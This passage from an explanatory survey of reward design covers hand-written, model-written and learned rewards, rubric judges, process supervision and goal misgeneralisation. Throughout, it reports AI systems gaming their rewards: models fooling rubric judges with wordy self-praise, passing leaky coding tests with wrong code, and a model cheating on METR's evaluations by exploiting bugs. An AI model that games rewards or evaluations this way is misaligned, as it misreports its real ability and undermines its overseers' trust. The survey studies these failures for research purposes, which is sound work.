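At α = 0 this is an ordinary weighted average. With a negative α, the worst qualities count more, so a controller can't make up for a badly misplaced edge by matching the current perfectly. For example, two equally weighted terms with qualities of 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.6 at α = 0 but 0.33 at α = −5. If the simulation passed an operating limit, it stopped and the controller received a large negative reward.

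The network learned to produce several plasma shapes, including two separate plasmas in the machine at once. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) improved on its accuracy in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, partly by making the reward more sensitive to small errors. As a simplified example, suppose quality falls in a straight line from 1 at an error of 0.5 cm to 0 at 5 cm. Reducing an error from 1.5 to 1 cm then gains only 0.11. If quality reaches 0 at 2 cm instead, the same improvement gains 0.33. They also gave the controller a running total of its error in the plasma current, so that it could correct small, persistent errors. Together with changes to training, these changes made the plasma shape up to 65 per cent more accurate in simulation, and tests on the tokamak supported the simulated results.

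In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) put a learned estimate inside a hand-written reward. They wanted high plasma pressure at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego without a disturbance called a tearing instability. A network trained on past experiments predicted a risk score. If the score was below a threshold, the reward was the normalised pressure, and otherwise it was the threshold minus the score. With a threshold of 0.5, a pressure of 2 and a risk score of 0.4 give a reward of 2, while a pressure of 2.5 and a score of 0.7 give −0.2. Engineers can check the predicted risk against what the plasma does next, and people still choose how much risk to accept when they set the threshold.

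### Rewards written by language models

A robot's reward is usually a short piece of code, which a language model can write. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the code of the simulated environment. The method repeats four steps:

1. The language model writes several reward functions.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a robot with each one.
3. A separate task score, such as distance run or the rate of success, picks the best.
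4. The language model receives a summary of how each term changed during training, and writes improved versions.

The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks. Some had little in common with the experts' rewards or even ranked behaviour in the opposite order, so a person reading the code might have rejected a reward that worked.

*Eureka* selects rewards using a task score that people wrote. If that score omits wear on the motors, the search can select a reward that trains a violent gait. Such omissions matter more on a real robot than in simulation. *DrEureka* (2024), by many of the same researchers, added safety instructions to the prompt and had the language model choose how much to vary friction and other physical properties during training. The researchers tested the results on a real four-legged robot, which also learned to balance on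 a yoga ball.

Some tasks have no adequate score. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes a system for training drivers in a racing game. A language model writes candidate rewards, and the system discards those that fit earlier preferences badly. It trains a driver with each remaining reward, and a second model compares every pair of drivers using video and driving data. A person then reviews only the driver that the second model ranked highest, judging the driving rather than the reward code, and gives feedback for the next round.

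People can also skip the code and have the language model judge the system's behavior. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a reward model to a language model's choices between stretches of simulated traffic, using the method Christiano and colleagues applied to human choices. Someone still has to check whether those choices reflect what a city's residents want.

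### How people design rewards

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) examines the risks of the trial and error that Knox and colleagues found in driving research. Its experiments showed that a reward can suit one learning algorithm, or one setting of it, and work badly with another. The researchers also watched reinforcement learning experts design rewards for a version of the hungry and thirsty creature's world described earlier, and found signs of the same overfitting. A team that later adopts a better algorithm may therefore be using a reward designed around the old one's weaknesses.

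The experts also tended to judge each situation separately, while the algorithm adds up rewards over time. For example, a designer might give the creature a reward of 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.8 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being thirsty. This ranking is sensible, but the creature can collect more reward by staying near the water than by making trips to the food, because it gets nothing while walking back thirsty.

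Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, asked whether people without AI expertise find it easier to state goals than rewards. A goal describes the desired final situation, and a planning program looks for the shortest way to reach it. Participants tried to specify an objective that would produce a given behaviour, and to predict the behaviour a given objective would produce. The researchers expected people to do better with goals. Participants strongly preferred goals, but did about equally well with both.

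The result comes from comparing two ways of stating an objective in simple, predictable tasks, so it doesn't show that non-experts could write a safe reward for a car. It also doesn't contradict Booth and colleagues, since people can be equally good at both ways and still make serious mistakes with each.

Rewards can in principle describe more than goals can. Suppose a museum robot should take visitors through a long gallery although a short corridor leads to the same exit. No description of the final situation makes the detour the shortest route, but a penalty for using the corridor can make it the best one. *Goals vs. Rewards* relies on a much weaker example in its proof, a reward of 0 everywhere, which makes all routes equally good. In the paper's own terms, such an objective would be underspecified, because it allows behaviour the designer doesn't want.

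### Repairing a hand-written reward

Designers who see a trained system misbehave usually edit the formula and train again. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* automates this process with human comparisons. The idea is that a hand-written reward is often right about most behaviour, so correcting it should take fewer comparisons than learning a reward from nothing. The repaired reward is

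r̂ = hand-written reward + g

where g is a neural network that starts at 0 for every step. The method trains a policy on the current reward and shows people whole runs from that policy beside runs from a reference policy, such as an older controller. It fits g to their choices and repeats the process. Comparing whole runs instead of short clips avoids some of the problems caused by people looking ahead.

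Many corrections could explain the same choice. Suppose the hand-written reward is average speed, and it gives 12 to a run in which cars block a motorway ramp and 10 to ordinary driving. A person prefers the ordinary run. To predict that choice with 88 per cent probability under the usual choice formula, the model must score the ordinary run 2 points higher than the blocked one. The method could lower the blocked run from 12 to 8 or raise the ordinary run from 10 to 14, but only the first change deals directly with the exploit.

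The method therefore adds two penalties to the usual loss for wrong predictions. One discourages changes to either run's score when the hand-written reward ranks the pair correctly. The other discourages changes to the preferred run's score when the ranking is wrong. Raising the ordinary run's score by 4 would add a penalty proportional to 4² = 16, while lowering the blocked run's score by 4 would add none. Both penalties are based on the assumption that a faulty reward usually scores bad behaviour too highly. They shrink over successive rounds, so the method can still correct a reward with a different fault.

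The researchers tested the method on the reward-hacking environments that Pan and colleagues built. It consistently did better than both learning a reward from comparisons alone and other ways of repairing the hand-written reward, and it needed substantially fewer comparisons to perform well. The method doesn't need a good reference policy, whereas the penalties that Laidlaw and colleagues tested work best when the system can safely stay close to one. But people comparing two runs still have to recognise the fault. Someone who watches the fast-moving motorway but not the queue on the ramp may prefer the wrong run.

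## When is a language model trained on checked results, and when on a learned judge?

Developers train language models on checked results where software can test the output, mainly in mathematics and code. The program that does this, called a checker, may compare a number with an answer key. It doesn't depend on anyone's attention, so it avoids the oversights people can make when they compare results. Writing, advice and conduct have no answer key, so developers train a reward model on comparisons or ask another language model to act as the judge.

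### One answer through each

Suppose the question is how many minutes a train takes if it leaves at 9.40 and arrives at 13.05. The model writes 16 answers, each with some reasoning and a final number in a marked place. The checker ignores the reasoning and gives a reward of 1 for 205 and 0 for anything else. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares each reward r with the rest of the group:

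A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an A of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question, which is the problem of sparse rewards again.

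Now suppose a user wants help with a letter to a friend whose father has died. The model writes several letters, and a reward model scores each one. If four letters score 3, 2, 2 and 1, the same formula gives the best an A of +1.41 and the worst −1.41. Training then proceeds as it did for the train question. But the score of 3 came from a network fitted to earlier choices between other texts. If those choices favoured long letters, the top letter may have scored highest because it was long, and there is no answer key that could be used to find the mistake.

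### Where DeepSeek used each

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two models trained with different mixtures of these signals. The first, R1-Zero, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without first imitating worked solutions. Its reward was the sum of two hand-written parts with equal weight. One part rewarded accuracy, which a program tested by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running code on test cases. The other rewarded putting the reasoning between the required tags. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

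DeepSeek used no neural reward model to judge final answers or individual steps in reasoning training, because it had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining them would also have taken a lot of computation and complicated the training process.

The checker did not score readability, and R1-Zero's reasoning mixed languages and was poorly written. For the second model, R1, DeepSeek therefore added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent and left mathematics performance about the same, but made coding slightly worse. DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer readable text.

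DeepSeek did use learned judges to train R1 to be helpful and safe. It trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses, and a safety model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, while the safety model scored the whole response, including the reasoning.

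DeepSeek trained R1 on these judgements for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training on preference-based rewards could lead to reward hacking. In one documented run, the helpfulness score kept rising while the model's results on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, got worse. The team could see this because it had a checked score to compare with the judge's, which a developer training a model only to write letters would not have had.

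Over the whole last stage of training, R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general responses, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while its AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1 to 79.8 per cent. This suggests that training with learned judges improved R1 in ways that training on checked results had not. However, GPT-4 Turbo, also a language model, scores the AlpacaEval responses, so part of the gain may reflect preferences that language models share.

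DeepSeek also used a method between checking results and relying on a learned judge. Some reasoning questions have a known answer that can be worded in too many ways for a simple rule to check. For these, the company gave its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 both the reference answer and the new answer, and used it to judge whether they agreed. This is easier than judging a letter of condolence, because the reference answer already defines what is correct. DeepSeek used these judgements to select examples for R1 to imitate, not as a reward in reinforcement learning.

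### Written scoring guides

Developers have tried to use rubrics to bring some of a checker's precision to open-ended work. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. If a parent asks what to do about a child's fever, the rubric might give 5 points for listing the signs that call for a doctor, 3 for asking the child's age and 2 for clear wording. A language model decides whether the answer meets each criterion. An answer that lists the signs clearly but doesn't ask the child's age gets 7 out of 10, or a reward of 0.7.

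*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) notes that a checker is a rubric with one criterion, such as a match with the known answer. Rubrics can therefore extend the same kind of training to tasks where quality has several parts. They can also supplement checkers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a study that got better results by using a checker for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open questions than by using either alone. Another study used rubrics to penalise spurious steps in mathematical solutions that a checker would have accepted.

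But a model still applies the rubric, and that model can have biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias favours long answers, flattery and answers that claim to be good. Suppose a plain answer to the parent has a true quality of 0.7. Another has a true quality of 0.6 but ends with a claim that it covers every warning sign, and the bias adds 0.2 for that claim, raising its score to 0.8. Noise may hide the difference in one comparison, but over thousands it averages out and the bias remains, so training favours the worse answer.

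Models do learn such tricks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work by He and colleagues, whose models fooled the judge with wordy evaluations of their own answers. They proposed extra criteria to counter this. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), Mahmoud and colleagues found that models can also meet a rubric's criteria while their answers get worse overall. For example, an answer can meet the criterion "mentions when to see a doctor" even if it puts that advice in the middle of forty other warnings.

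*Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on medical and science rubrics with one judge, then had a stronger judge grade their answers to questions from other benchmarks. The models learned to satisfy the first judge without writing better answers.

The proposed remedy removes a random part of each rubric at every training step. At a dropout rate of 40 per cent, about six of ten criteria count at each step, so a trick that exploits a single criterion earns nothing in about two steps out of five. Rates of 30 to 50 per cent worked best. Scores from the stronger judge improved by up to 3 per cent on one benchmark and 7 per cent on the other, and the gap between the judges narrowed. The gains are modest, and because the stronger judge is also a language model, the test can't detect a weakness that both judges share.

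*RubricArmor* acts earlier, repairing faults in the rubric before training begins. The two methods can be combined, because a judge can still be biased even with a better rubric.

### Models that judge their own kind

DeepSeek trained the helpfulness judge for R1 on the choices of another language model, DeepSeek-V3, which compared pairs of responses. V3 and R1 come from the same base model, so this was close to a model judging its own work. As a precaution, DeepSeek had V3 compare each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and averaged the results. It also kept only pairs with a clear difference and made sure that preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths overall.

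Querying V3 four times reduces random errors, and changing the order of the responses reduces any bias toward whichever comes first. Neither helps if V3 consistently scores a certain style higher, which is a particular risk here because a model from the same family as R1 is more likely to give high scores to the style R1 already uses.

A checker can help keep a learned judge accurate if the judge's task has a known answer. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, had a model read a worked solution, label each step as right or wrong, and then predict whether the final answer was correct. They rewarded only the final prediction. Checking the steps often helps to predict the result, so the model also got better at checking steps, even though its training data had no step labels. A model with 4 billion parameters performed strongly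 on an error-finding test after training on only 3,200 solutions. The method needs training problems with known answers, so it can't by itself produce a judge of letters.

### Rewarding the steps or the answer

A judge that scores each step would ease the credit problem, because a model that gets a 20-step solution wrong would learn where it went wrong. Two studies, in 2022 and 2023, compared this approach with rewarding only the final answer, and their results seemed to conflict.

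In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model on grade-school math problems. One version trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer, and another learned to imitate solutions written by people. Each wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers picked one by majority vote or with the help of a reward model. They counted wrong final answers and had people check how many of the right answers came from solutions with at least one faulty step.

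| Model trained on | Solution picked with | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

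The two kinds of training led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but training on final answers led to far more faulty reasoning. One solution correctly concluded that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but included the false statement that "there are 2 days in a day". The reasoning figures are noisy because the raters often disagreed. In the first row, the share judged faulty is 7.9 per cent if both raters had to find a fault and 31.7 per cent if one was enough.

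Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model only to predict whether the final answer was right. It agreed with people's labels for the steps 85 per cent of the time, but with its own training labels only 77 per cent of the time. The researchers suspected that it could recognise a bad step more easily than it could work out the answer. When they trained the language model on this reward model's scores instead of directly on the final answers, faulty reasoning fell from 12.4 to 5.5 per cent, so the learned judge did better than the checker whose results it had learned from. They warned that this may not hold in other fields, where a bad step is less likely to spoil the result.

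In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI used models based on GPT-4 and much harder competition problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first mistake. The step-level reward model learned to predict these labels, and scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was right. Five steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.90, but if one of them drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.28.

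To save effort, the researchers mostly showed people solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model, since each contained an error the model had missed. In smaller experiments, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as useful.

The step-level model picked a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of the test problems. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from for each question, it was right 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3 per cent for a majority vote. The two reward models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with smaller models, using the large step-level model instead of people to label the data. Training on step labels gave better results at every amount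 of data.

Lightman and colleagues think the amount of data explains most of the disagreement. The trends in their results suggest that a few step labels work about as well as many final-answer labels, and that step labels pull ahead as their number grows. Uesato and colleagues had labels for only 1,560 solutions, about a fiftieth as many as Lightman and colleagues. The two groups also used different problems and base models, so no single cause is certain. Both groups agree that step labels are worth having when the reasoning itself matters, for instance to a student.

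The 2023 study used the reward model only to pick solutions, not to train the language model. A judge's flaws matter more when a model is trained on its scores. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on step scores can exploit quirks of the reward model without reasoning better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also objects that a learned judge of steps brings back the gaming that checkers had removed for final answers. Its method uses software to check each step of a program against the step's declared input and output types. This needs no labels but works only for steps with declared types.

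### Cheaper step labels

Most later work has tried to avoid paying people to label steps. One method, described in the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), stops a solution after a given step and has a model finish it many times. The step's score is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. If 6 of 8 attempts succeed from step 3 but only 1 of 8 from step 4, the scores are 0.75 and 0.125, and step 4 probably contains a mistake. Fan and colleagues object that this method takes a lot of computation and that its scores can fail to reflect whether a step is right. For example, a capable model may notice a mistake and recover from it, which gives the bad step a good score.

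These scores estimate the chance of eventually succeeding, so they are values, like those assigned to chess positions. Adding them up as rewards therefore risks the confusion of means and ends that Marklund and colleagues described. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines the process reward as the sum of the scores for all steps, so a solution of five steps at 0.9 each earns 4.5, and the same solution padded to ten steps earns 9. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) notes that step-by-step feedback can produce long, unnecessary reasoning if nothing limits the solution as a whole. Multiplying the scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, favors shorter solutions, since five steps at 0.9 give 0.59 and ten give 0.35. Rewarding only the change in score from one step to the next would be a form of potential-based shaping, so padding would gain nothing.

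Formal proof software is another source of labels. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a program verifies every step. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses labels from Lean to train a judge that assesses proofs written in ordinary language. These labels are more reliable than a model's and cheaper than an expert's. But the trained judge still predicts whether a step is right, and it can make mistakes.

### When wrong code passes

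A checker tests only what its author thought of testing. Suppose the task is to write a program that finds the largest number in a list, and every test list is sorted from smallest to largest. A program that returns the last number would pass all the tests.

Good tests take work to produce. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two contest sites that do not publish their test cases, and had a language model write programs to generate tests for them. DeepSeek threw out any test that a known correct solution failed, and chose tests that caught known wrong solutions. This process can only guard against the kinds of mistake that appear in those wrong solutions. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a similar precaution for repairs to larger software projects, in which the tests must fail on the faulty version and pass on the repaired one.

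*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit by Rajan of two public sets of coding problems used for training, in which 25 to 28.5 per cent of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. The share of wrong rewards may be much lower, because a model might rarely write a wrong solution that passes. But the error persists, because the same wrong program passes every time. Suppose that 2 of 16 programs are right, 6 are wrong but pass, and 8 fail. All eight that pass get A = +1, so three quarters of the reinforcement goes to wrong code, and the model will write more wrong code in the next round.

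These passes are accidental. *The Verification Horizon* treats reward hacking as a special case, in which the system looks for a way to pass without solving the task, for example by finding the official solution online. Better test coverage helps prevent accidental passes, but stopping deliberate exploits also requires controlling what the system can access while it works.

### Effects beyond the exploited task

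Learning to exploit a checker, known as reward hacking, may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in November 2025 that reward hacking in production-like training had such effects, and that changing the instructions reduced them. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also found that once models began to hack their rewards, they scored clearly worse on tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what their developers intend. Models that never learned to hack showed no such change.

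The instructions that helped told the model during training that exploiting the reward was acceptable in that setting. Models trained this way behaved about as well on the wider tests as models that had never hacked. One plausible explanation is that a model learns to break rules more generally when it exploits the reward against the rules, but not when it has permission. The instructions limit the wider effects but do not fix the checker, so the developer still has a model that has practised the exploit.

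The researchers also tried to teach the same idea through artificial documents instead of instructions. The resulting model said much more often that reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour, even under hostile questioning. But this did not protect it from the wider misalignment, so the model's stated belief was a poor guide to what the training had done.

Exploits also make it harder to measure what models can do. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It counted the model as cheating when it exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task didn't allow.

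| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, even though the model and its answers are the same. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It also noted that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The evaluation took place under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post, but METR reports that it did not change any of its conclusions because of this.

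METR was reassured that OpenAI could detect the model's bad behaviour, partly because the company had not trained against the model's written reasoning. Such training would pressure the model to hide its intentions. This also matters when rewarding reasoning steps, because the reward would shape the text people read to find out whether a model is cheating.

### What developers weigh

The time each judgement takes matters because training needs so many. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers. People judging one answer a minute would have needed nearly 89,000 hours. A program can quickly compare 5.3 million numbers with an answer key, but tests of large software projects can take a long time to run. DeepSeek gave this as the reason it had not used large-scale reinforcement learning much for software engineering.

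The need for coverage often favors a learned judge, which can assess almost anything. A checker can confirm that a program works, but not that the next programmer will understand it. Uesato and colleagues advise rewarding results when there is a reliable and complete measure of them, and rewarding the process otherwise. Few tasks outside mathematics and games have a complete measure, so developers often combine reward signals.

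When developers combine a test-based reward with a judge's score, their method of combining them affects how easily a model can game the total. Suppose a correct program earns 1 and the judge adds up to 1 for good reasoning. If developers add the two scores, a wrong program with reasoning rated 0.9 earns 0.9, nearly as much as the 1.1 earned by a correct program with reasoning rated 0.1. Posterior GRPO, described in the survey of reasoning models, gives the reasoning reward only when the program is correct, so the wrong program earns nothing. The judge's score can then influence which correct solutions the model learns to produce, but can't make up for a failed test.

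When no checker can limit the judge in this way, developers can limit how long they train on the judge, as DeepSeek did with R1.

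## What happens to each kind of objective in situations nobody foresaw?

Developers can control which situations a system is trained on, but its users will put it in situations that its training did not include. Researchers call this difference distribution shift.

An unforeseen situation can cause three kinds of failure. A hand-written objective gives no weight to things its designer left out. A learned objective gives a score to everything, including things its training data never covered. And a system trained on a correct objective may have learned to pursue a different goal that coincided with it during training.

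### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of a hand-designed reward failing in a situation its designer didn't foresee. An engineer builds a robot to reach a target. She expects only dirt and grass, so she writes a reward for getting there quickly and staying off the grass. In use, the robot comes to a field of lava. The reward has no penalty for lava, so the robot drives into it if that is the shortest way.

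Their remedy is for the robot to treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. The engineer chose a reward that produced good behaviour on the maps she had in mind, so it is informative about those maps and much less so about others. In a simplified form, the robot calculates

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × e^(β·V(w)) / Z(w)

Here w is a candidate for the true reward, P(w) is its prior probability, and ∝ means "is proportional to". V(w) is the total reward, measured by w, that the robot would earn on the training map if it followed the written reward. β is larger when the engineer is better at writing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward she could have written.

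Suppose the target is worth 10 points and each square of dirt carries a penalty of 1. On the training map, the robot can cross six squares of dirt or take a shortcut over four squares of grass. The engineer set a penalty of 2 for each square of grass, so the robot takes the dirt path and scores 10 − 6 = 4. With a penalty of 1, it would have taken the shortcut.

If grass really costs 2, the shortcut is worth only 10 − 8 = 2. With β = 1, she would write 2 instead of 1 with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e²), or 88 per cent. If grass costs 1, the shortcut is worth 6 and the probability is 12 per cent. A robot that started with equal probabilities for the two costs should therefore assign a probability of 88 per cent to a true cost of 2.

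Suppose two candidate rewards are the same for grass but differ for lava. One gives lava a penalty of 1, like dirt, and the other gives it a penalty of 100. The training map had no lava, so V and Z are the same for both candidates. If the candidates were equally probable before training, they still are. The robot then encounters a map with a direct route over three squares of dirt and one of lava, and a detour over eight squares of dirt.

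| | If lava costs 1 | If lava costs 100 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 6 | −93 | −93 |
| Detour | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot choose the plan with the best worst case, which is the detour. Averaging over the two candidates would also favour the detour, because the direct route averages −43.5. But if the robot gave the high penalty a probability of only 1 per cent, the direct route would average about 5 and averaging would send the robot into the lava, whereas worst-case planning would still choose the detour.

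Comparing worst cases requires a common reference point, since adding a constant to a reward changes its worst case but not the behaviour it favours. If every candidate reward assigns 0 to the starting square, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure. In preliminary tests, a reference point based on typical behaviour on the training map worked best, probably because the test maps were fairly similar to it.

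The main experiments used small simulated maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and 5 per cent of each test map was lava. When the robot could identify each kind of terrain directly, the method avoided lava reliably and did much better than following the written reward literally. The method also worked when two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about lava on the test maps, where it looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The robot went to the target that both sensors identified.

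In harder tests, the robot received 50 measurements for each square and had no label for lava. The method still worked well when the engineer fitted the reward directly to these measurements. All methods did much worse when she first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target. Because the classifier had only those three labels, it sometimes labeled lava as "target".

Worst-case planning makes the robot avoid good surprises along with bad ones. It would detour around the unfamiliar squares even if they held a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. The method also fails if no candidate is close to the true reward, and it assumes that the engineer's errors are random, whereas people often repeat the same mistake.

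### Scores without data behind them

In the harder lava tests, the engineer fitted the reward to measurements, so it was already a learned reward. It gave lava a value, but no sample determined whether that value was high or low. *GIFT* (2026) describes the same problem in robots that learn a reward from human demonstrations, and tries to reduce it by tying the reward to the person's broader intent.

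*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an assistant that learns to book flights by finding weights that predict a traveller's past choices. Her true weights are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night. The assistant instead finds weights of 1, −5 and 2. The table shows one of her past choices and a possible new one.

| | Flight | True score | Learned score |
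|---|---|---|---|
| Past choice | Cost 7, non-stop, night (chosen) | −10 | 9 |
| | Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| | Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| New choice | Cost 3, non-stop, day | −3 | 3 |
| | Cost 9, non-stop, night | −12 | 11 |

The learned weights predict the past choice correctly because only one flight was non-stop and the traveller strongly dislikes stops. But when two flights are non-stop, the weights lead the assistant to wrongly book an expensive night flight instead of a cheap daytime one.

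Reward models for language can fail on much smaller changes. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered pairs of good and bad responses from a standard test in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. For example, they added quotation marks, introduced typos, paraphrased the text, or put the comment "bad" after every line of code in both responses. All ten leading reward models they tested became less accurate, and some did worse than chance.

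In the original mathematics problems, the correct solution always gave its answer in a box and the wrong one always put it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95 per cent to 73 per cent, which shows that part of its original accuracy came from choosing boxed answers.

They then trained a reward model to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase, and compared it with one trained in the ordinary way. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

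| | Ordinary training, original text | Ordinary training, altered text | Paraphrase training, original text | Paraphrase training, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Paraphrase training reduced the drop in accuracy on altered text in every category, even though most of the alterations were not paraphrases. But it also lowered accuracy on the original text. In the safety category, the model with ordinary training was more accurate even on altered text, so a smaller drop doesn't always mean a better judge.

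Reward models also have trouble with new subjects and with responses from unfamiliar language models. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that accuracy is highly sensitive to which language model wrote the responses. This matters because a reward model has to judge a policy whose writing changes during training. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) searches for responses that a reward model misjudges and adds a small number of them to its training data. This made the model more robust to the kinds of change tested, but the paper doesn't claim that the method can find every kind of failure.

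### Whether uncertainty gives a warning

If a reward model could detect unfamiliar text, its developers could at least know when its scores might be unreliable. The usual method is to train several networks and measure how much their scores differ. Suppose three networks score a familiar answer 3.5, 4 and 4.5, and an unfamiliar one 1, 4 and 7. Both answers average 4, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 3 for the second. Developers can subtract a penalty for this uncertainty, or ask a person to judge the second answer.

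The evidence that such warnings work is mixed. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) found that existing methods generally help identify the more reliable predictions, but their performance varies between datasets. Its own method did best on all three datasets it used. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared the common methods and found that model size and the starting network mattered most. Starting from a network already tuned to judge responses worked better than starting from a general language model, as most earlier work had done.

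Averaging the networks' scores doesn't correct an error that all the networks share, such as a preference for boxed answers, and measuring the spread doesn't reveal it. A narrow spread is therefore weak evidence that a score is correct, although a wide one is a good reason to check it.

### A correct reward and a different goal

A system trained on the right reward may still pursue something else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. In training, they rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the trained agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin.

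In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an aim that only coincided with the intended one during training. The CoinRun agent, for example, scores badly on a correct reward, unlike a system that hacks a faulty one.

An agent that has learned to move right instead of seeking the coin may still collect many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent in *CoinRun* and found that it got the coin in 59.1 per cent of levels, while a player that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.5 per cent. A developer who looked only at the agent's success rate could have concluded that it was looking for the coin and often failing to reach it.

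Langosco and colleagues also examined their agent's value network, which estimated the value of each situation. Its estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, although the estimated value was highest just before the wall. The value network had therefore learned to favour the wall, while the network that chose actions had learned to go right.

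In another of their games, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Marklund and colleagues showed how a faulty reward can turn a means into an end, but here the agent pursued keys as an end even though it was rewarded only for opening chests.

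Shah and colleagues found similar behaviour in other settings:

- An agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a guide that used a wrong order, the agent kept following it and collected penalties, although it could observe its own rewards. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random.
- Another agent had to collect apples and could pick up shields against monsters. It trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In games of 200 steps, it went on collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, at the expense of apples.
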